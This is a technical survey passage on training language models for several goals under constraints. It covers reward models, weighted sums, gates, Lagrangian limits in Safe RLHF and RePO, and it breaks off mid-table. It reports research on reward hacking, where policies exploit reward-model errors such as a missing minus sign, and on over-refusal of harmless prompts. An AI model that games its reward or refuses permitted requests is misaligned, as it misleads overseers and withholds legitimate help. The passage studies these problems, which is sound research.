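# Training language models on several objectives under constraints set by rule-based and LLM judges

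## Why training on several goals at once is hard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used the method to build InstructGPT in 2022, and most chat assistants since then have been trained with some version of it.

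Training a language model gets harder when a developer has several goals for it. An assistant should answer questions well, decline to help with crimes and get its arithmetic right, but a response can do well on one of these goals and fail another. One family of methods turns some goals into quantities to maximise and the rest into constraints, which a response must meet regardless of its other merits. Judges, which can be ordinary programs or language models, check whether each response meets the constraints.

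### The RLHF pipeline

The pipeline starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word or piece of a word across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, so that it learns to imitate those responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains the limits of this method. Good demonstrations are expensive, a fixed set of them does not adapt when requirements change, and there is seldom one correct response for qualities like tone or safety. People find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one.

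So the next step collects comparisons. For a prompt x, the model generates two responses and a person picks one. A reward model then learns to predict these picks. Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the final layer for one that produces a single number, the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, links the numbers to the picks:

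P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the one they rejected.

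The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero and no built-in threshold for an acceptable response. A reward model can rank two dangerous responses correctly without its scores showing that both are dangerous.

In the last step the language model itself trains by reinforcement learning. Researchers call it the policy at this point, since it amounts to a probability distribution π over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The quantity to maximise is

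E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here E is an average over prompts and the policy's responses, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's responses, measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference. It equals zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference would rarely produce. The objective penalizes drift because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference may get high scores that no longer reflect the quality of its responses.

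The coefficient τ sets how much reward the KL penalty subtracts per unit of divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a reward point, and they noted that it might be unnecessary.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, and it keeps training stable by limiting how far each update can move the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents a reward model followed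 by PPO as the standard pipeline.

With PPO, the developer has to combine every goal into a single number, the reward r. The goals start to interfere with each other when they are combined.

### Two prompts

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses. The other, as shown on the paper's conference slides, begins by explaining that this requires careful planning and patience, then starts listing steps. An annotator ranking purely for helpfulness should prefer the second response because it is more complete and better organised, while one ranking for harmlessness should prefer the refusal.

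If a developer asks annotators only which response is "better", each annotator has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the reward model learns a blend of their weightings that nobody chose. To avoid this, Dai and colleagues had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also had annotators label each response safe or unsafe, since a comparison can show which of two responses is safer without showing whether either is safe.

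The opposite mistake, refusing harmless requests, is easier to overlook. For *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) built a test set of harmless prompts that are likely to trigger refusals, such as "How to kill the lights". An over-cautious model refuses because of the word "kill", even though the user only wants to turn off the lights.

Researchers track two error rates. The safety violation rate is the share of harmful prompts that the policy answers unsafely, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. A policy can bring the first to zero by refusing every prompt, or the second to zero by refusing none. Lowering both is harder because the policy must tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar.

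### Anthropic's attempt in 2022

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were among the first to train one model to be both helpful and harmless and to study in detail how the two goals conflict. Crowdworkers produced a dataset for each goal. For helpfulness, they asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and chose the more *harmful* response, which then counted as the worse one in training.

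Reward models trained on only one of these datasets did far worse than chance on the other. A model trained only on helpfulness data usually gave the more harmful response the higher score, as with the serial killer prompt. If helpfulness and harmlessness were merely unrelated, it would have gotten about half of the harmlessness comparisons right.

Mixing the datasets mostly solved this problem, and it worked best for large reward models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness data from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest this is because larger models are better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones. If so, part of the apparent conflict between the goals came from the small models' limited ability.

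Earlier in the project, many of Bai and colleagues' policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. Refusing requires little more than recognizing a harmful request, so the harmlessness score quickly reached the top of the range covered by the reward model's training data, while helpfulness could still improve.

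They also blamed their own data. Workers always picked the worse response, so the harmlessness data showed what to avoid but gave almost no guidance on how to answer a harmful request well, for example by explaining the problem and trying to talk the person out of it. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly fixed the evasiveness. The eventual models trained on both goals were still very helpful, and *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up paper, reports that they were significantly more harmless than models trained on helpfulness alone.

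These findings come from 2022 models and one company's crowdworkers, so the numbers should not be applied to current systems. The pattern is still instructive because it had two causes. The goals conflict on some prompts, and the early policies were also worse than they needed to be. Better data and larger models recovered some of the loss without making performance worse on any goal.

### Domination and the Pareto frontier

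Standard vocabulary distinguishes those two things. The following example assumes that only four policies are attainable and gives them invented scores out of 100.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 |

One policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Policy 2 dominates Policy 4, so anyone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to pick Policy 4. Among Policies 1, 2 and 3, every gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other. These three policies form the Pareto frontier, the set of attainable policies that no other attainable policy dominates.

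Moving from Policy 4 to Policy 2 is an improvement everyone should accept. Moving from Policy 2 to Policy 1 gains 20 points of helpfulness but loses 30 points of harmlessness. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the model is for, so no training algorithm can settle the question.

In practice, developers don't know where the frontier lies. They see only the policies they have trained so far, and a better method can produce one that dominates them all. Anthropic (2023) claimed such a result for *Constitutional AI*, which uses a written list of principles to train harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models both more helpful and more harmless than models from standard RLHF, and the answers were less evasive. The loss of helpfulness that had seemed necessary for safety in 2022 was therefore at least partly due to the training method.

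All of this assumes that the scores can be trusted, and often they can't.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward while failing the goal that the reward stands for. Xu and colleagues give a clear example from their own reward model. The prompt asks for the simplified value of 9 · (12/7) · (−35/36), which is −15. The reward model gave 4.75 to a response that cancelled the common factors but lost the minus sign and answered 15. It gave only 4.59 to a response that cancelled the same factors, kept the sign and got the correct answer.

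Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.16 means that people would be predicted to prefer the wrong answer about 54% of the time, so the reward model scored the right and wrong answers almost equally. This makes sense because the two responses read almost identically, and a model trained on comparisons has probably learned much more about what a good explanation looks like than about whether the arithmetic is correct.

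One mis-scored pair is only an error, but it turns into reward hacking when reinforcement learning acts on it. The policy generates thousands of responses and each update favours those that score higher, so if some kind of wrong answer reliably scores higher, training produces more of it. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. It discourages drift from the reference model but, as Xu and colleagues point out, does not repair the reward model. The reference model also probably assigns about the same probability to a solution with one missing sign as to a correct one, so the penalty would barely distinguish them. Their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), is meant to address this problem by counting reward only for responses that pass a set of judges.

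Another of their examples also shows why such checks are useful, though they may not have intended it to. The prompt asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is a perfect cube. A response that looks the number up in a hard-coded list, in which several entries are not cubes, scored 1.8. A response that tries to calculate the answer scored 0.96, and Xu and colleagues label it as the high-quality one. But this response is also wrong, because it takes an integer square root instead of a cube root and so returns False for 27. Whoever applied the label evidently missed the error, which running the code on a few numbers would have exposed.

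Human comparisons are an unreliable standard. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of the pairs they checked. They also found that workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, so a reward model that predicted the workers' choices perfectly would reward broken links.

Even if the scores were perfect, RLHF would still maximise their average, so many slightly better responses could make up for a few terrible ones. Bai and colleagues used the raw score as the reward because earlier work had done so. They wrote that there was "no good reason" for this choice and expected that penalising bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs. An average is the wrong measure for some requirements, such as never giving bomb-making instructions, because good responses to other requests don't make up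 for a violation.

A developer who trains a model on several goals has to make decisions that the basic pipeline leaves open: which goals to maximise and which only to keep within a limit, who or what will check each response, and how to tell whether the model improved or only its scores did.

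## Choosing between weights, gates and limits

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, but a developer with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness has two. A weighted sum adds them in fixed proportions. A gate checks each response, and the result determines which reward counts. With a limit, training maximises one reward while keeping the average of the other above a chosen level. The options differ mainly in whether a large gain in helpfulness can make up for harm.

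### Weighted sums

With two objectives, the weighted sum is

r(x, y) = w · r_help(x, y) + (1 − w) · r_safe(x, y)

where w lies between 0 and 1 and a higher r_safe means a less harmful response. With more objectives, each has its own weight and the weights add up to one.

The main attraction of a weighted sum is that PPO still receives a single reward, so nothing else in the pipeline has to change. If both weights are positive, the policy with the highest average sum is also guaranteed to lie on the Pareto frontier, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that this guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, because training then ignores improvements in that objective even if they would not worsen the other.

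The effect of a particular weight is hard to predict, though. Separately trained reward models can have very different spreads. If helpfulness scores typically vary by ten points and harmlessness scores by one, setting w = 0.5 will train the policy mostly for helpfulness. Rescaling the scores helps, but the developer still has to train a model to see a given weight's effect. Evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced policies either, as Das and Dennis showed in 1997 for optimisation problems in general.

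A weighted sum also lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −1 and 1. With weights of 0.5 each, the dangerous answer gets 0.5 and the refusal gets 0. Changing the weights to 0.6 for harmlessness and 0.4 for helpfulness puts the refusal ahead, but a dangerous answer with a helpfulness score of 4 would still score higher than the refusal.

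### Llama 2's gate

Meta used a gate to train the chat versions of Llama 2, the family of open models it released in 2023. It had one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each giving a score between 0 and 1, and it had flagged the prompts that might draw unsafe responses. The reward was

r(x, y) = r_safe(x, y), if x is flagged or r_safe(x, y) < 0.15

r(x, y) = r_help(x, y), otherwise

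A response to an ordinary prompt therefore received its helpfulness score unless the response itself looked unsafe. Helpfulness didn't count on flagged prompts. Meta then rescaled the rewards to keep training stable and to balance them against the KL penalty.

Unlike a weighted sum, this gate never adds helpfulness to the score of a response that fails the check. But it depends on the check being accurate. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses caught by the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe (precision), but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses (recall). The prompt flags were meant to cover some of the unsafe responses it missed.

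Switching between two reward models can also make training favour the less safe of two responses. Suppose two responses to an unflagged prompt have safety scores of 0.14 and 0.16. The first fails the safety check and receives 0.14 as its reward. The second passes and receives its helpfulness score, which happens to be 0.05. Setting the reward of every failing response to zero avoids this as long as passing responses receive positive rewards, but then the reward no longer distinguishes narrow failures from severe ones.

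On flagged prompts, only the safety model's score discourages needless refusals, so this kind of gate can encourage over-refusal. CGPO differentiates further between prompts, using separate reward models and judges for each kind of task.

A developer can also apply a gate to the comparisons instead of the reward. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) includes such a method as a simple baseline. If both responses in a pair are safe, DPO trains the model to prefer the more helpful one. Otherwise, it trains the model to prefer the less harmful one. With GPT-4o as the judge, this baseline scored 5.60 for helpfulness and 6.53 for harmlessness on Llama-3.1-8B, while Safe RLHF, which sets a limit on harm, scored 5.94 and 8.44. On Mistral-7B, Safe RLHF was more harmless but much less helpful, scoring 3.40 for helpfulness against the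 baseline's 4.90. Safe RLHF also trains with PPO instead of DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

### Limits

With a limit, the problem becomes

maximise E[ r_help(x, y) ] subject to E[ r_safe(x, y) ] ≥ b

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) trains language models by maximising a primary objective while keeping the others above thresholds that the developer can adjust.

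A limit is easiest to choose when the constrained quantity has a clear meaning. If r_safe is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, then requiring an average of at least b = 0.99 allows at most one unsafe response in a hundred, and the developer can choose that figure before training. Ordinary reward-model scores have no natural zero, so a limit on them is harder to choose in advance. During training, the limit is usually enforced by a multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while it complies.

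The developer can still choose the limit b badly. If no attainable policy meets it, the problem has no solution. If the most helpful policy already meets it, the limit has no effect. Training also doesn't reward harmlessness beyond b, even when a policy could become much safer with almost no loss of helpfulness.

### A policy that no weights select

Limits can reach some policies that weights can't. Suppose training could produce only the three policies below. The last three columns show their weighted sums for different values of w, the weight on helpfulness.

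| Policy | Helpful | Harmless | w = 0.50 | w = 0.54 | w = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.550 | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.575 | 0.565 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.540 |

None of them dominates another, so all three are on the frontier, but B never has the highest weighted sum. A's sum is 0.2 + 0.7w, B's is 0.7 − 0.25w and C's is 0.9 − 0.6w. A beats B when w is above 0.526, and C beats B when w is below 0.571, so at least one of them beats B at every weight. A developer who tried every weight would see the result jump from C to A at about 0.538 and might conclude that there was nothing in between.

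A harmlessness limit of 0.7 rules out A and selects B, which is more helpful than C. Gradually raising the limit from zero selects A up to 0.2, B up to 0.7 and C up to 0.9, so it reaches every point on the frontier.

In the same way, every policy on any frontier is a solution for some limit b. If b equals a frontier policy's harmlessness, no other policy can meet the limit and be more helpful, because it would then dominate the frontier policy. Agnihotri uses this to trace a frontier by varying the harmlessness threshold.

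If the developer can use any random mix of attainable policies, every policy on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. For example, using A for two sevenths of responses and C for the rest would give an average harmlessness of 0.7 and an average helpfulness of about 0.47, slightly better than B. Mixes in other proportions give the other points on the straight line between A and C. B lies just below that line, so a mix dominates it and it is no longer on the frontier. Lee and colleagues note that assuming any mix is available is an idealisation for a single model, because one set of parameters may not be able to reproduce an arbitrary mix of two policies.

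At the weight where A and C tie, every mix of them has the same weighted sum, so the weight doesn't determine the proportions, whereas a limit of 0.7 does.

The KL penalty softens the jump. For a fixed prompt, the ideal policy under a weighted sum with a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ )

which changes gradually with the weights. Suppose A, B and C are three responses to one prompt, equally likely under the reference model, and w is 0.538. With τ = 0.1, the ideal policy chooses B about 31% of the time. With τ = 0.001, it chooses B about once in 200,000 responses, so a weak penalty brings the jump back.

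Whether mixing is acceptable depends on what the harmlessness score measures. If it is the share of harmful prompts answered safely, the mix is no worse than B, since each fails on 30% of them. But if each response has its own score and B's responses all score close to 0.7, the mix's responses from A, about 29% of its total, would typically score around 0.2, far below any of B's.

A limit on average harmlessness doesn't solve this problem. It would select the mix over B, since the two are equally harmless on average and the mix is more helpful. If every response has to be safe, the developer needs to check each one individually, as a gate does.

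### Producing a family of trade-offs

Developers rarely know in advance which weight or limit they want, and users may want different ones. The direct solution is to train a separate policy for each weight, but this requires a full training run and another copy of the model for every trade-off.

Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, need only one run per objective. The developer starts from one model, trains a copy on each reward, and then averages their parameters:

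θ(w) = w · θ_help + (1 − w) · θ_safe

Changing w takes no further training. Averaging creates a new model that nobody has trained directly, unlike the random mix of A and C, which alternates between the responses of two trained models. The method therefore depends on behaviour changing fairly smoothly as the parameters move from one model to the other. Bone Soups, a later variant, uses unequal combinations of the rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, so that each model is trained on both before averaging.

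Liang and colleagues use a related method called preference vectors. For each goal, they train two models with DPO, one on the original comparisons and one with the labels swapped. If the goal is helpfulness, this produces a helpful model and an unhelpful one. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a vector, and the developer adds a multiple of it to a base model. Adding a goal takes two more training runs but leaves the existing vectors unchanged.

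Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues, avoids reinforcement learning. It starts from the ideal policy for a weighted sum with a KL penalty, which satisfies

w · r_help + (1 − w) · r_safe = τ · log( π / π_ref ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Now take a pair of responses from the helpfulness comparisons and write Δ for the value at the preferred response minus the value at the rejected one. The prompt term cancels, which leaves

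Δr_help = [ τ · Δlog( π / π_ref ) − (1 − w) · Δr_safe ] / w

MODPO trains the policy by minimising the average of −log σ(Δr_help), the same loss used to train an ordinary reward model. If the more helpful response is also safer, the policy has to favour it by a larger margin. If it is less safe, a smaller margin is enough, and the policy may even favour the other response. With w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. The safety reward model needs training only once, but each weight requires training a separate policy.

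A preference-conditioned policy takes the weights as part of its prompt, so one model can cover the whole family. In Lee and colleagues' version, a prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Training draws different weights for different prompts and scores each response with the corresponding weighted sum. In their example, the prompt asks which animals to hunt for fun. The model lists game animals when all the weight is on helpfulness, adds advice about local laws and licences when the weights are equal, and refuses when all the weight is on harmlessness.

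This is convenient for a quality like humour, where tastes differ. It is riskier for safety, because anyone who can edit the instruction can set harmlessness to zero. A developer who wants every user to get the same safeguards has to control that part of the prompt.

The policy may also follow the weights it is given only loosely. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that the rewards of responses generated under different weights overlapped substantially in MO-ODPO, an earlier method that conditions on weights and trains with DPO on newly generated responses. They added a training term that makes a response more likely under the weights that produced it than under other weights. On a safety dataset with Alpaca-7B, their measure of how much rewards vary under the same weights fell from 0.62 to 0.29. This variation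 is not visible on a frontier where each point is an average over many responses.

### Hypervolume and two results from 2026

Researchers often compare whole frontiers by their hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area covered by rectangles that each stretch from a fixed reference point to one policy's scores. With more objectives, it is a volume. A larger hypervolume means that the policies score higher, cover a wider range of trade-offs, or both.

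With (0, 0) as the reference point, policies A, B and C from the example have a hypervolume of 0.465. Without B it would be 0.39, so a method that can find only A and C would score lower. Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point. If that point were (0.3, 0.2), the worst value on each objective, the rectangles for A and C would have no area and B would account for the entire hypervolume. Hypervolumes from papers that use different reference points or reward models are therefore not comparable.

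MAESTRO, by Lee and colleagues, trains a preference-conditioned policy with PPO. Earlier methods draw their training weights from a fixed distribution, whereas MAESTRO keeps shifting the distribution towards the weights where the current policy scores worst. The best fixed distribution depends on the objectives. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), a distribution concentrated near equal weights was the best of three for trading harmlessness against helpfulness, but the worst for trading humour against helpfulness.

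They trained LLaMA-2-7B on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, and obtained these results for harmlessness and helpfulness:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate run per weight | 11 | 101.9 | plotted only |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 18.5 | 8.79 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.48 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.1 | 6.60 |
| Panacea | 1 | 20.4 | 7.72 |
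| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.59 |

Rewards-in-Context learns by imitation from prompts that state target reward values, and Panacea builds the weights into the model's layers. The hypervolumes are averages over five runs. Lee and colleagues also report that MAESTRO matched or exceeded the separate runs. This is surprising because a policy trained for a single weight can specialise in it. The separate runs probably had not reached their best possible scores.

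How much a better method can gain depends on how strongly the goals conflict. On BeaverTails, the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models preferred the same response in 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scores would agree in about half. In a summarisation task, the reward models for quality and faithfulness agreed in 44% of pairs, and MAESTRO's hypervolume was close to that of Bone Soups (1.478 against 1.470). Developers can measure how often their reward models agree before training.

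In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum but relax it during training. They argue that ordinary training stalls when the updates for different goals cancel out, even though a temporary loss on one goal might lead to a better policy. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, estimates how much better or worse than expected each token is for each goal. If a token is worse for one goal but better for the others on balance, the method shrinks the penalty for that loss.

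On BeaverTails with Llama-3.1-8B, Tan and colleagues report a hypervolume about 32% higher than that of Rewards-in-Context. But the method is a poor fit for requirements that shouldn't be traded away. With only two goals, any token that hurts harmlessness and improves helpfulness gets a reduced penalty. At the temperature they list in their settings, a helpfulness gain of 1 cuts the penalty for harm to about 24% of its original size. The method also reduces the penalty for hurting helpfulness when a token improves harmlessness, but nothing in it keeps harm below a fixed level.

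The ranking of methods also varies between papers. Xie and colleagues found that MO-ODPO was the best of their baselines on HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B. Its hypervolume was 1.68, compared with 0.68 for rewarded soups. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B and found that its policies barely changed when they varied the stated weights. They attribute this to their setup, since the original work used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all its parameters.

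### When the training rewards score the frontier

The scores on these frontiers usually come from the same reward models that trained the policies. If a policy learns to exploit a reward model, its point on the frontier moves outward even though its responses have become worse. Lee's and Tan's groups used the same two reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, both built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. Their frontiers therefore share any flaws in those models and don't independently confirm each other.

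Lee and colleagues tested the objection by rescoring the existing responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the frontier of Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original reward models more than the goals those models were meant to measure.

The new scores also exposed a flaw that affected every method on HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had most of the weight, policies refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but the held-out one penalised them. With the new scores, the half of every frontier that favoured harmlessness got worse on both objectives. The apparent trade of helpfulness for safety was partly over-refusal. This problem didn't appear on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right.

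Tan and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF with the same harmlessness model, so their frontiers on that dataset may have the same flaw. They also used the LLM DeepSeek-V3.2 as a held-out judge on 500 test prompts. It gave their method an average of 7.49 out of 10, compared with 7.03 for the next best multi-objective method, and ranked the four multi-objective methods in the same order as the reward models did. But they report its scores only for equal weights, so the evidence for the rest of each frontier comes only from the reward models. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell real progress towards the frontier from overfitting to the reward models.

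Two scorers' results for the same method can differ by more than the gap between methods. When Liang and colleagues compared five methods on Llama-3.2-3B, rewarded soups ranked last for helpfulness under a preference model but second under GPT-4o. BFPO, a variant of DPO that ranks helpfulness and harmlessness together, ranked second under the preference model and last under GPT-4o. A developer choosing for helpfulness would therefore have picked a different runner-up with each scorer, and GPT-4o isn't necessarily the better judge.

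## Enforcing a limit with a cost model and a multiplier

Enforcing a limit on average harm requires a harm score with a meaningful zero point and a way to make training respect the limit. Ordinary RLHF has neither. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues at Peking University, provides both. Researchers still use it as the baseline for newer methods.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

Annotators labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations, drug abuse and animal abuse. The categories also cover vulgar language and "controversial topics, politics", so a response can be labeled unsafe without being dangerous. Annotators agreed with each other somewhat more often when they ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%).

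The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response, the loss is

−log σ( C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_w · C(x, y_w) ) − log σ( s_l · C(x, y_l) )

where s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which leaves the zero undefined. The other two fix it, because they increase when a safe response has a high cost or an unsafe one has a low cost.

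Dai and colleagues explain the label terms by imagining a response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(C) is the probability that a response with cost C is more harmful than the borderline one. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of being unsafe, and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance.

The border is only as accurate as the cost model. In the first of three training rounds, the cost model matched 96% of the safety labels in its test data. In the next two rounds it matched about 85%, perhaps because those rounds included prompts that researchers had written to elicit unsafe responses. At that accuracy, the cost model gives about one response in seven a cost with the wrong sign.

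### How the multiplier works

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise the average reward while keeping C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy might give. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every possible response, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ] subject to E[ C(x, y) ] + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d. With d = 0.5, for example, the average cost has to be −0.5 or lower.

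The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a separate constraint. Writing J for E[C] + d, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, the problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[ R(x, y) ] − λ · J

where λ is the multiplier. If J stays positive, raising λ makes the penalty as large as necessary, so a policy that breaks the limit cannot be the solution. If J is negative, the best λ is zero and only the reward matters.

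Training alternates between the two sides. PPO updates the policy with the current multiplier, and then the multiplier changes according to

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J

where α is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs serves as the estimate of J. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive. The PPO step gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), so a larger multiplier shifts the emphasis without making the whole update larger. The same machinery can also limit the reward itself, when a developer does not trust very high scores.

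Here are three updates with α = 0.1, a starting multiplier of 1 and invented values of J:

| Step | J | λ before | λ after | New weight on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.49 | 2.01 | 67% |
| 3 | −3 | 2.01 | 1.10 | 52% |

In the first step, ln λ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4, which multiplies λ by about 1.49. In the second step, ln λ rises by 0.1 × 1.49 × 2, or about 0.3. By the third step, the policy is safer than the limit requires, so ln λ falls by about 0.6.

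Suppose a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −1. At the start, R − λC is 1 for the dangerous answer and 0 for the refusal, so training favours the dangerous answer. After the first update, the refusal scores 0.49 and the dangerous answer 0.02, so training favours the refusal. After the third, the dangerous answer scores higher again, at 0.80 against 0.10. The favoured answer changes whenever the multiplier λ crosses 1.33.

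The update also reacts slowly when λ is small, because the change in ln λ is proportional to λ. At λ = 0.01, an excess of 4 raises the multiplier by only 0.4%. If a policy complies for a long time and then starts producing harmful responses, the penalty will take a while to build up.

### The Alpaca-7B experiment

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often answers harmful requests. In each of three rounds, they generated responses, had them annotated, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current policy with prompts and added the successful ones to the training set.

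Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training. Human judges also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, these gains mean people would prefer its response to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

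These gains come from the whole pipeline, including the new data and the red-teaming, so they don't show what the multiplier contributed. To isolate its effect, Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν between 0.01 and 100. According to GPT-4's comparisons with Alpaca-7B, policies trained with ν at 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and those with ν at 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Policies with ν at 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

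In theory a fixed weight can do just as well, because once the multiplier settles at a value, the policy maximises the same quantity as it would if the developer had fixed the weight there from the start. Seven widely spaced weights may have missed that value. The multiplier's clearest advantage is that it finds a suitable weight in one run, from a limit the developer can state in advance.

The ranking term in the cost model also seems to matter. When Dai and colleagues used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less.

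### When the average is safe but the responses are not

Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every response lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. Suppose a policy gives ten responses, nine with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8. The average is (−9 + 8) / 10 = −0.1, so with d = 0 the policy meets the limit and the multiplier falls, although one response in ten is badly unsafe. A margin of d = 0.5 may not help. The policy could meet it by lowering the cost of its nine safe responses from −1 to −1.5, for example with sterner refusals, and leaving the unsafe one as it is.

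Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". To demonstrate it, they trained a model whose average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, max(C, 0), before averaging. A very safe response then counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. In the example, the average that drives the penalty becomes 8 / 10 = 0.8 instead of −0.1.

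In each batch, RePO trains safe responses on the reward alone. It trains unsafe responses on a combination of reward and cost, weighted by 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ) as in Safe RLHF. The average positive cost can't be negative, so λ never falls, and the developer sets a cap on how high it can rise.

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai's group released, and compared the result with published Safe RLHF and SACPO models. SACPO uses DPO to train for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

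| Method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
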